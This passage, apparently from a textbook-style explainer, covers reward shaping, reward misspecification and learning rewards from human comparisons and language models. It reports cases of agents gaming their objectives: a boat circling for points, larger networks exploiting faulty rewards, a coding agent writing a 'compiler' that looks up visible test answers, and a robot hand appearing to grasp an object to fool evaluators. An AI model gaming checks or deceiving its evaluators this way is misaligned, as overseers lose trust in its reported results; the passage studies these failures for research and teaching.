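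With a discount factor below 1, the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, and the sum becomes γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The formula for F includes γ so that the terms still cancel. A single lap may add slightly more or less than zero, but a complete episode that ends at a potential of zero still adds exactly −Φ(s₀).

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward that isn't a difference of potentials will change the best policy in some task. A designer can therefore rely on such a reward only by knowing more about the task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* say this half of the proof makes strong assumptions about how situations can lead to one another, assumptions that other researchers later weakened. The notes also mention that the first half has been extended to potentials that change over time.

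### Four positions on a road

Klassen illustrates the difference with a bicycle that has four positions on its way to a goal. Each move forward or back loses one point, except the move from position 4 to the goal, which earns 100. One designer adds 3 points for each move forward between the four positions. Another assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the positions and 9 to the goal, then adds the change in potential to each move's reward, without discounting.

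| | Original reward | Bonus of 3 for moving forward | Change in potential added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward, before the last | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Last move, to the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Straight from position 1 to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| From position 1 to position 4 and back | −6 | 3 | −6 |

An agent that rides straight to the goal earns 106 points under either scheme. With the simple bonus, it can also ride to position 4 and back for a net gain of 3 points. It can repeat this indefinitely, so without a time limit it earns the most by never finishing.

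With potentials, the agent still earns 6 points from its three moves forward, but its three moves back cost 12 points instead of 3. The whole trip costs 6 points, exactly as it did under the original reward. The 106 points for the direct route are the original 97 plus 9, the difference in potential between the goal and position 1. (The goal's potential doesn't need to be zero here because every finished ride ends there.)

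### How a safe bonus can be a bad guide

Ng and colleagues' result is about which policy is best, not how long an agent takes to find it. The ideal potential for a situation is the highest total reward the agent could still earn from there. In Klassen's example, this is 97, 98, 99 and 100 for the four positions and 0 for the goal. Every move forward then earns 0, since −1 + 98 − 97 = 0, while moving back from position 2 earns −2, so the agent can recognise the right move by looking one step ahead. But writing down this potential requires having already solved the task.

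In practice, designers have to estimate it. Ng and colleagues tested estimates in small grid worlds, where the agent moved in its chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The agent lost one point per step, so they used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. In another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. If the direct trip takes about t steps, the potential was −0.9t at the start and −0.7t after the first flag.

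Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why a poor estimate can harm learning. He compares two agents that use Q-learning, the method on which DQN is based. Each agent keeps a table of the future reward it expects from each action in each situation. The first starts with an ordinary table and receives potential-based rewards. The second receives no extra rewards, but has Φ(s) added to all its starting estimates for situation s. Wiewiora proves that the same experiences change both tables by the same amounts, and that the agents then behave the same way under nearly all the usual methods of choosing actions.

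A potential is therefore equivalent to a first guess about what each situation is worth. If the guess is too low, the first action that works moderately well may look better than everything the agent hasn't tried, so the agent may keep repeating it. Wiewiora notes that finding the goal can then take exponentially long. If the guess is too high, each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so the agent moves on to untried ones. In tasks without chance, the time to find the goal grows only polynomially with the number of situations and actions.

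A misleading potential can slow learning. Suppose a room has a wall across it, like the one that spoiled the docking robot's nearness reward, and the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the dock. The robot then loses potential with every step towards the gap at the far end. Docking is still the best policy, as long as the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, but the robot may spend a long time pressed against the wall before it learns to dock.

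Another limitation is that potential-based shaping doesn't change the updates of the simplest policy-gradient method if all the episodes start in the same state. That method weights each episode by how far its total reward is above or below the batch's average. Shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every complete episode's total, which shifts the average by the same amount, so a batch of failures still produces a zero update. Shaping can help only methods that learn from individual steps, as Q-learning does, or that use predictions of future reward.

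This may be one reason why adding rewards of this type to MiniGrid games changed training time so little in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. The lights in the corridor of doors helped much more because the robot kept its points at the end of the episode. They were also harmless, but only because the route with the most lights happened to be the right one.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, roboticists have mostly used ordinary reward shaping, and most studies of potential-based shaping have used grid worlds and other small problems.

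### Taking the bonus away again

A designer can also use a bonus that may change the best policy, and remove it once the agent has learned to succeed. Cossio, Lizzio Bosco and colleagues (2026) did this in *AlphaCNOT* with an agent that shortens programs for quantum computers. The programs consist entirely of CNOT gates, each of which flips one quantum bit, or qubit, if another is 1. These gates are prone to error, so shorter programs are more reliable.

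A square table of zeros and ones, with one row per qubit, describes what such a program does. Applying a gate adds one row to another, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The agent starts with the program's table and has to turn it into the *identity*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The gates it used, in reverse order, form a new program that does the same thing as the original.

The natural reward is 1 for reaching the identity and 0 otherwise. Cossio and colleagues did not start training with it because an untrained agent would have no chance of solving an episode. They first used a reward based on the *Hamming distance*, the number of matrix entries that differ from the identity. For a program that swaps two qubits, all four entries are wrong at first, and the solution's three gates reduce the distance to 3, then 1, then 0.

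This reward encourages the agent to correct as many entries as possible with each gate, which may not lead to the shortest program. So halfway through training, Cossio and colleagues switched to the pass/fail reward. That reward would have been useless at the start, but it was no longer sparse because the agent could now solve the puzzles.

They compared this schedule with one that used the distance reward throughout, for the same total number of training steps. The agent uses neural networks to guide a search through possible gates, and the table includes a version of the agent with the search turned off.

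| Average number of gates | Distance reward only | Distance, then pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 qubits, search turned off | 9.63 | 9.59 |
| 5 qubits, 50 simulated continuations per move | 8.35 | 8.11 |
| 8 qubits, one attempt per program | 23.28 | 23.05 |
| 8 qubits, best of 100 attempts | 20.11 | 20.62 |

The gains were small because the agent's programs were already close to the shortest possible length. On 100 test programs with five qubits, the shortest possible versions average 8.01 gates. With one attempt per program, the agent averaged 8.42 gates with the distance reward and 8.16 with the two phases, so the switch removed more than half of the excess. Without search, the switch made hardly any difference. With eight qubits and 100 attempts, the agent did slightly better when the distance reward stayed in place, though Cossio and colleagues consider the two results comparable.

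On many real machines, only certain pairs of qubits can interact. For these machines, Cossio and colleagues made the switch after 80% of the training, and the average program then became 9% to 15% shorter. They didn't train a comparison agent on the distance reward alone in this setting, so some of the improvement may come from further training.

An earlier system for the same problem used a pass/fail reward from the start instead of a distance reward, but began with easy programs and moved on to harder ones. That also works, but the designer has to decide which programs are easy.

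### The boat

Potentials and two-phase training both rely on the original reward being right. The reward was wrong in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how an agent learned to play it. The player scores by hitting targets along the route and gets no points for progress around the course, even though most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats.

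OpenAI's researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and they included the game in an internal test of how well agents learn racing games. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

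According to OpenAI, the boat's reward was the game's own score, with no shaping reward added, and the researchers' mistake was to treat that score as a measure of racing. Even so, people often give the boat as an example of bad reward shaping. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), for instance, write in *Specification gaming* that the agent received a shaping reward for hitting targets along the track, which made going in circles the best policy.

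Potential-based rewards preserve the original ranking of policies, so adding them to the game's score would have left circling as the best policy. To fix the problem, OpenAI would first have had to make finishing the race the main reward and treat the targets as a guide. It could then have used the number of targets currently knocked down as the potential. The agent would gain a point for each target it hit and lose it when the target reappeared, so circling the lagoon would earn nothing overall.

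OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone tries to finish the course, or from people's judgments of the agent's attempts. It thought even a little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. It also suggested training an agent on many games and having it infer the goal of this one, but warned that the agent could infer wrongly. For example, an agent that had played many racing games with small penalties for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

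### What happens when the agent gets better

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a weak agent may do what its designer wants only because it can't find the loophole in its reward. A better algorithm might find it, so the same small error could become more serious as algorithms improve. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this idea with four simulations in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. For each simulation, they wrote a "true" reward and one or more faulty versions of it, for a total of nine faulty rewards. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and measured how well the agents did on the true ones, while varying the number of parameters in the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

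| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Did larger networks do worse on the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic policy | Too little weight on health | No |
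| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Survival with little shooting instead of points | No |
| Insulin doses | Health risk instead of total cost | Yes |

In one of the traffic simulations, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but they rewarded the agent for the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge.

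Suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 metres a second and another car is waiting on a ramp. If it merges, all 21 cars will drive at 25. If it stays on the ramp, the average speed is 28.6, because 20 cars drive at 30 and one at 0. A reward based on average speed is therefore higher when the car stays on the ramp, even though its passenger will never arrive.

Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a *phase transition*. At a certain network size, the faulty reward rose sharply while the true reward fell. Results from smaller networks would not have predicted the change. Checking whether the two rewards usually agreed would not have helped either, because they were positively correlated in most cases, even for agents that had learned to exploit the difference. The correlation was even higher early in training.

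Besides larger networks, longer training and more precise control could lower the true reward. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm with either faulty reward. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer with a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, its true reward rose and then fell. In traffic, an agent that could control its acceleration more precisely earned about the same faulty reward but a lower true reward.

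Some of these failures are much less clear-cut than the car on the ramp, because they depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because strict rules are unpopular when few people seem to be ill. In the insulin simulation, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. They scored worse because the true reward was based on the cost of treatment, though many patients would prefer their policies.

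Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that people had judged acceptable. Each detector they tested did well on some tasks but little better than guessing on at least one.

They expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as developers spent more on training, and some later work supports them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the risk grows with a model's abilities, especially when it can use tools or influence its own evaluation. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold in model size in its test environment, much like Pan and colleagues' phase transitions. Visible hacking appeared only in language models that could also reason about what a flawed evaluator would accept when tested on this directly.

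*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in a mathematical model of an agent and its environment, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a faulty reward will cause a catastrophe unless the designer has put an astronomical amount of information into the reward. If the agent's abilities are limited enough, a modest amount of information can produce a useful reward. The proof doesn't establish where today's systems fall between these extremes.

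*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) points the opposite way. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as a database's separate commands. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

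No model closed the gap completely, and it was wider on larger tasks. Among the worst tenth of results, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad, because a weak model that tries to build a working database and fails to connect its parts produces the same gap as one that cheats. Their agents were already trained and were using the tests to improve a program, whereas Pan and colleagues studied what agents learn from a faulty reward during training.

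*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied training and found less hacking in larger models. A better reward reduced it further, but in the best case, with a 32-billion-parameter model, the hacking rate was still 11.9%.

These results can be reconciled if a more capable agent becomes better both at the intended task and at finding loopholes. When the loophole is easier than the task, as it often is for a program that only has to pass separate tests, a weak agent takes it, while a stronger one may be able to do the real work. The weaker agent behaves better when the loophole is harder to find, as it apparently was for the small networks on the highway. But a stronger agent will still tend to use the loophole if it earns more than the intended behaviour, as it did for the boat, which would have scored less even by driving a perfect race.

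## The backflip taught by human comparisons

OpenAI suggested using people's judgments as one remedy for the circling boat, and it tried this the following year in a joint project with DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-written reward with a reward model trained on people's choices between short clips.

Earlier researchers had also taught agents through human ratings and rankings. But a modern agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can watch it all. A reward model lets the agent practise on its own between human judgments.

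### Acting, comparing and fitting

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a policy-gradient method updates its policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. A program takes pairs of clips from the agent's attempts, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the program drops the pair.
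3. A training procedure adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

As the agent improves, the clips show better behaviour, and the person's answers begin to separate good attempts from very good ones.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because they found that comparisons were more consistent. A contractor took three to five seconds over each pair. Clips gave the reward model much more information per answer than single frames would have, and single frames would have been only slightly quicker to judge because people needed a moment to understand what they were looking at.

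To find informative pairs, the program fitted three reward models to different samples of the answers, considered ten times as many pairs as it needed, and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### From choices to rewards

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. If these numbers add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

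P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so P is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or 71%.

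| Difference in predicted reward, R₁ − R₂ | Chance that a person prefers the first clip | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% |

The last row shows why the allowance is useful. People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the right answer is obvious. The allowance raises the predicted probability of such a mistake on this pair from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 20. Without it, training would distort the reward model to make the mistake less surprising.

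Fitting the model means making people's answers as probable as possible. In the simple version of the formula, each answer pushes the preferred clip's total up and the other clip's total down, in proportion to the probability the model had given the opposite answer. In the example, the push is proportional to 0.27 if the person chooses the first clip and 0.73 if they choose the second, which the model had rated less likely.

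The formula uses only the difference between the two totals. Adding 100 to the reward at every moment wouldn't change the predictions, so the comparisons can't be used to determine which reward should be zero. The researchers therefore shifted the rewards to average zero and rescaled them to a fixed spread. This suits policy-gradient training, which also depends only on how attempts differ.

### Nine hundred comparisons

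To teach Hopper the backflip, one of the researchers compared about 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI, the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. If each clip lasted a second and a half, the researcher saw at most 45 minutes of that experience, or about 1%. The robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again.

This agent began by acting at random, as one with a hand-written reward does. In the robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained network. For the backflip, that would be about 225 pairs of clips of a robot twitching and falling over, almost certainly with no backflips.

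The comparisons were still useful because a person can judge which of two failures is closer to a backflip. If one clip shows the robot falling on its face and the other shows it falling on its back, a pass/fail reward gives 0 to both, but the evaluator can choose the second. After a few dozen answers like this, the reward model predicts more reward for turning backwards, including in attempts that nobody has watched. The agent's failures now receive different rewards, so the updates can favor the better attempts. Later the evaluator can prefer a robot that leaves the ground to one that topples, and a robot that lands on its foot to one that lands on its head. The learned reward is therefore dense, like the formula that OpenAI's researchers wrote by hand.

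The same method taught a two-legged running figure to move forwards on one leg, using 800 comparisons. With about 1,300, an agent in the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. As with the backflip, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and showed the results in videos. To get numerical results, Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress.

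### Passing cars in Enduro

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the usual reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The researchers also ran versions with synthetic comparisons, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher score. These runs help show whether any benefit comes from learning from comparisons at all or from having a person make them.

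Enduro gives the clearest evidence about exploration. The player scores by overtaking cars, which random driving rarely does. An agent trained on the game's score with A3C, a policy-gradient method, learned little. Synthetic comparisons had the same problem, because they were based only on the score, which is the same for any two clips in which the agent passes no cars. People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their comparisons outperformed the one trained on the score.

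The advantage must have come from the human feedback, because the method was otherwise the same. But only one run used human feedback, and A3C was part of the obstacle, since DQN reached comparable results on Enduro from the game's score alone. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues later combined DQN with comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), and their agents beat a human expert at Enduro even when the comparisons were synthetic.

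Human comparisons also worked better than synthetic ones on Ant, the four-legged robot. The usual reward includes a small bonus for staying upright, but the written instructions to the contractors made standing upright the first priority and speed only a tie-breaker. If neither robot was upright, the contractors were to prefer the one whose body was higher. The researchers credit the better result to this ordering, a form of reward shaping that a designer wrote in a few sentences of English instead of code.

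On Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. An agent trained on synthetic comparisons eventually performed close to one trained in the ordinary way, so the game could be learned from clips. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the short clips confused the people judging them.

### Judging a clip by where it leads

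The formula assumes that people add up how good each moment of a clip is. The contractors seem to have judged Enduro clips differently, giving a car credit for closing in on another before it had passed. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

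Suppose the docking robot loses one point per move until it docks. In one clip it makes two moves towards the dock, and in another it makes two moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, although almost anyone would prefer the first. The second clip has a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two moves and needs two more to get back to where it started, while the first has a regret of 0.

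A reward model that fits such answers has to give more reward for moves towards the dock than for moves away from it. If it fits them perfectly, the best move in every situation earns 0 and every other move earns the negative of its regret, so a move away earns −2 here. Ng, Harada and Russell's ideal potential produces the same reward, but a designer could write it down only after solving the task. People can supply the same information by comparing clips, one pair at a time.

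Knox and colleagues think this explains why the 2017 method works so well despite its poor model of how people choose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) supports the first part of the argument, since it found that regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did.

Real reward models only approximate regret. If the model overvalues a few moves, a loop that brings the robot back to its starting square may have a total reward above zero. The robot then gets more reward by repeating the loop than by docking, as the bicycle did. The argument also assumes that people can recognise a step in the right direction, which is easy when they are judging a robot in an empty room but much harder when they are judging a game they have played for five minutes, as the 2017 contractors had.

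### When every clip is a bad one

A person can only compare what the agent has done. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) point out in *PEBBLE* that an untrained agent visits few situations and does nothing coherent in them, so people find the first clips hard to judge and their comparisons provide little information.

Lee and colleagues' agent therefore explores before anyone gives it feedback. At first, its only reward is a bonus that grows with the distance between its current situation and the most similar ones it has already seen. After this phase, the clips show a variety of movements, so the person has something to choose between. They taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017.

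Exploration accounts for only part of that saving. Their training method also reuses old experience, recalculating all past rewards each time the reward model changes. Exploration and this reuse both helped when they tested them separately on a four-legged walking task. They reported no measure of how good either backflip was.

In harder games, comparisons may not be enough to get an agent started. Ibarz and colleagues gave agents up to 6,800 synthetic comparisons on nine Atari games. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games with rare rewards, the agents made no progress from comparisons alone. They did make progress when they first imitated recordings of an expert, and even a fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, made a significant difference.

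The comparisons in this test came from the game's score, so they couldn't reward Joe for getting closer to the key. In principle, a person could reward that progress, as the contractors had done in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues found signs that people tried this in runs that combined recordings with human comparisons. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But these preferences produced "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating a fruitless behaviour because the reward model gave it a high reward. On Montezuma's Revenge, Breakout and Pong, human comparisons gave clearly worse results than synthetic ones.

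Informal shaping by people can thus fail in the same way as a hand-written bonus. Such shaping worked for Enduro, where getting closer to a car nearly always helps the player pass it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the right direction keeps changing, and a clip of less than two seconds doesn't show whether a step to the left is part of a good route.

### Endless rallies and a false grasp

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips it was trained on. Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained agent loses nearly every point, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and very few won.

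Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents. This did not help significantly in any of the nine games, and in three of them, including Montezuma's Revenge, the new agents did much worse. Those agents found behaviour that the reward model overvalued, so the predicted reward rose while the game's score collapsed.

When people keep comparing new clips during training, they can correct such errors. When an agent begins to exploit a fault in the reward model, that behaviour soon fills the clips, the evaluators mark it down, and the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Hand-written rewards have no such built-in correction. Lee and colleagues found that a two-legged robot could earn the maximum score on a standard walking reward while using only one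 leg. With 200 human comparisons, they trained it to walk on both.

This correction depends on the evaluator noticing the fault. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators preferred those clips, and more such comparisons would have reinforced the trick. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

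People can't reward or penalise what they can't see. The standard robot tasks subtract points for large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from their versions because torques are invisible in a video. A robot trained this way could look graceful while badly straining its motors.

### A drone that loops the loop

Most research on learning from comparisons has stayed in simulation. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) used comparisons to teach acrobatics to a real 220-gram, four-rotor drone. The main manoeuvre was the powerloop, a series of repeated vertical circles. They trained the policies in simulation, then ran them on the drone without further training.

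Merk and colleagues also wrote a dense, sensible-looking reward by hand. It gave points for speed along a target circle and subtracted points for leaving the circle's plane and for jerky commands. They then compared its rankings of pairs of simulated flights with a person's. Leaving out ties, the reward and the person agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

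The annotator had designed the reward, so the disagreement can't come from misunderstanding the task. Merk and colleagues attribute it to qualities such as smoothness and timing, which people see in a whole manoeuvre but which are hard to score moment by moment.

The 39% figure probably makes the hand-written reward look worse than it was. The program was designed to include pairs on which its reward models disagreed, and these were likely to be close calls. Only one annotator judged the pairs. Without knowing how often two people would agree on them, it is hard to tell how much of the 39% is error in the reward and how much is inconsistency in human judgment. The policy trained on the hand-written reward also flew powerloops on the real drone.

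Still, the comparisons were enough to train a drone without that reward. Collecting 1,000 usable answers and training the policy took 4 hours and 43 minutes, and the drone flew continuous powerloops. The researchers used the same settings and new comparisons to teach it a vertical figure of eight, for which they had written no reward.

The evaluators could judge the shape of a flight but not its energy use or how fast the drone rotated about each axis, and the camera angle could make a manoeuvre look better or worse.

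Finding the backflip in the first place was still difficult. Merk and colleagues began with the same kind of unsupervised exploration as *PEBBLE*. During training, they also used five reward models and gave the agent a bonus where the five disagreed, but agents often got no further than half a flip. In another version of the paper, the researchers note that the lack of a shaped reward to guide early exploration makes this problem worse.

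To measure the effect of their changes, the researchers trained agents on synthetic comparisons based on the hand-written reward. Their method earned 88.4% as much reward as training directly on the hand-written reward, while an established comparison method earned 55.2%. Each figure averages only three runs, which varied so much that the size of the improvement is uncertain. The test also measures success by the hand-written reward, even though the person who designed that reward often disagreed with it.

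*UBP2* (2026) addresses the same difficulty with an agent that learns its reward entirely from comparisons, without demonstrations, earlier experience or a pretrained reward model. The agent uses its uncertainty to guide exploration.

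## Robot rewards written by language models

A reward model replaces the designer's code with people's judgments. Other researchers have kept the code but have a language model write it by trial and error, as human designers do.

### How experts write rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in the field, mostly graduate students, spend an hour designing a reward for a game called Hungry Thirsty.

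The game takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose a learning algorithm and wrote a reward by picking four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

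A reward of 1 for each step without hunger matches the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Still, 97% of participants shaped the reward. For 53% of them, the best policy under the reward they submitted was not the best policy for the task, at least in layouts where food and water were far apart.

This usually happened because people ranked the four situations from worst to best and gave each a number to match. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty only, 0.3 for hungry only and 1 for neither. With these numbers, an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on most steps. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the walk to the food takes nine steps, so the agent has a 61% chance (1 − 0.9^9) of becoming thirsty on the way. It then loses a point for every step back to the water. The best policy under this reward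 is to drink forever. Like the rewards for the circling bicycle, these numbers fail because an agent maximises its total reward. Only 30% of the participants mentioned this as they worked.

Many participants also fitted their reward to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one valid in at least the easy layouts. They retrained agents on all of these people's rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 participants, a reward they had dropped did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm.

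How well a reward function works can depend heavily on the learning algorithm. With one reward function, an agent trained with a version of DQN spent 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, while an agent trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, spent only 107. The gap was smaller but still large in 30 further runs.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to state the task and measure success, and one to help the chosen algorithm learn. Their percentages come from one small game in which designers chose four reward values, but designers must choose many more for a real robot.

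### The reward design problem

This advice builds on a distinction that Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto drew in 2009. The *reward* is what the agent learns to maximise, and the *fitness* is the score by which the designer judges the trained agent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which introduces a benchmark called BIRD, states their *reward design problem* as finding

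R* ∈ arg max_R E[F(A_M(R))]

R is a candidate reward function. A_M(R) is the policy that the training procedure A produces when an agent trains on R in the environment M, and F is that policy's fitness. Training involves chance, so E averages the fitness over possible training runs. The solution R* is the reward function with the highest average fitness.

For a robot that has to pick up a cube, R might reward the robot for moving its hand toward the cube, touching it and lifting it. F would be the share of attempts in which the robot picks up the cube.

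The formula includes the training procedure, so the best reward can change when the algorithm changes, as it did in Hungry Thirsty. The best reward can also differ from the fitness. In a version of the same game, Singh and colleagues got the best results with rewards of −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry only, 1 for thirsty only and 0.5 for neither. Because −0.01 is slightly higher than −0.05, drinking raises the agent's reward even before it has ever eaten.

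Fitness can be a simple pass/fail test because the agent doesn't train on it. A designer needs it only to compare finished policies, which works as long as some of them occasionally pass.

### Propose, train, evaluate, revise

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the search for R with the language model GPT-4. Their system works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what a reward can measure, but not the existing reward.
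2. It writes 16 reward functions as computer programs.
3. The system trains a policy on each program that runs, and measures the policy's fitness.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, along with figures showing how each part of its reward and the fitness changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds, for a total of up to 400 training runs. The figures in the last step can show, for example, that a penalty stayed the same throughout training and so had no effect. When GPT-4 received only the fitness, average scores on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

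Eureka's rewards beat human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The benchmark's designers had tuned the training settings to make the human rewards work, which favoured those rewards. But Eureka chose its rewards using the same fitness score as the comparison, while the human rewards were used unchanged.

Eureka did better still when it started from a human-written reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. The mistakes in Hungry Thirsty fit this explanation.

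The BIRD paper describes one round of such a search. A simulated robot arm had to press a button, and the language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which ran without errors. The policy trained on the best one, which included rewards for reaching, centring and pressing, succeeded in 89% of attempts, while the policy trained on the worst one never succeeded. The system kept the best reward function and asked the model to revise it.

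The eight rewards came from the same model and the same instructions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) investigated how much differences between such rewards matter in DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained agents on several model-written rewards, several times each. Differences between the rewards accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, though the figure could be as low as 66%. The result of using the first reward a model writes therefore depends heavily on chance.

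### A search in which every trial is a training run

A sparse reward forces the agent to search through action sequences. Eureka and its successors give the agent a dense reward instead, but they have to search for that reward. Each trial in this search is a whole training run rather than one episode. A typical search in BIRD trains 40 policies for a million steps each. RDA, a later system, needs 20 to 40 hours on a graphics processor for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 hours for a humanoid robot.

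With so few trials, the search can succeed only if the language model's guesses are good from the start. The BIRD researchers checked the guesses using a measure of the distance between two reward functions, which is 0 if both have the same best policies and about 0.7 if they are unrelated. On ten robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods they examined wrote rewards about 0.2 away from the benchmark's own, while random rewards were 0.65 away.

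Revision didn't make the rewards more similar to the benchmark's rewards, and greater similarity didn't generally produce a better policy. The researchers think later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms instead of changing the structure, which would explain why each round helped less than the one before.

More trials help on hard tasks. In *R²E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of rounds in a search that tested 16 rewards per round. On a task in which robot hands manipulate a pen, the final success rate was 39% after one round, 65% after three, 90% after five and 92% after seven.

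A search over rewards can also begin with nothing but failures. On a lifting task called LiftUnderarm, every reward in R²E's first round led to zero fitness, so the scores could not be used to tell which reward was closest to working. But a language model can read the failed programs and try a different idea, and R²E asks it to do this in some of its attempts. Later rounds found rewards that worked. This is a single example, and the model could still fail to find a reward that scores above zero.

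### Which parts of the method matter

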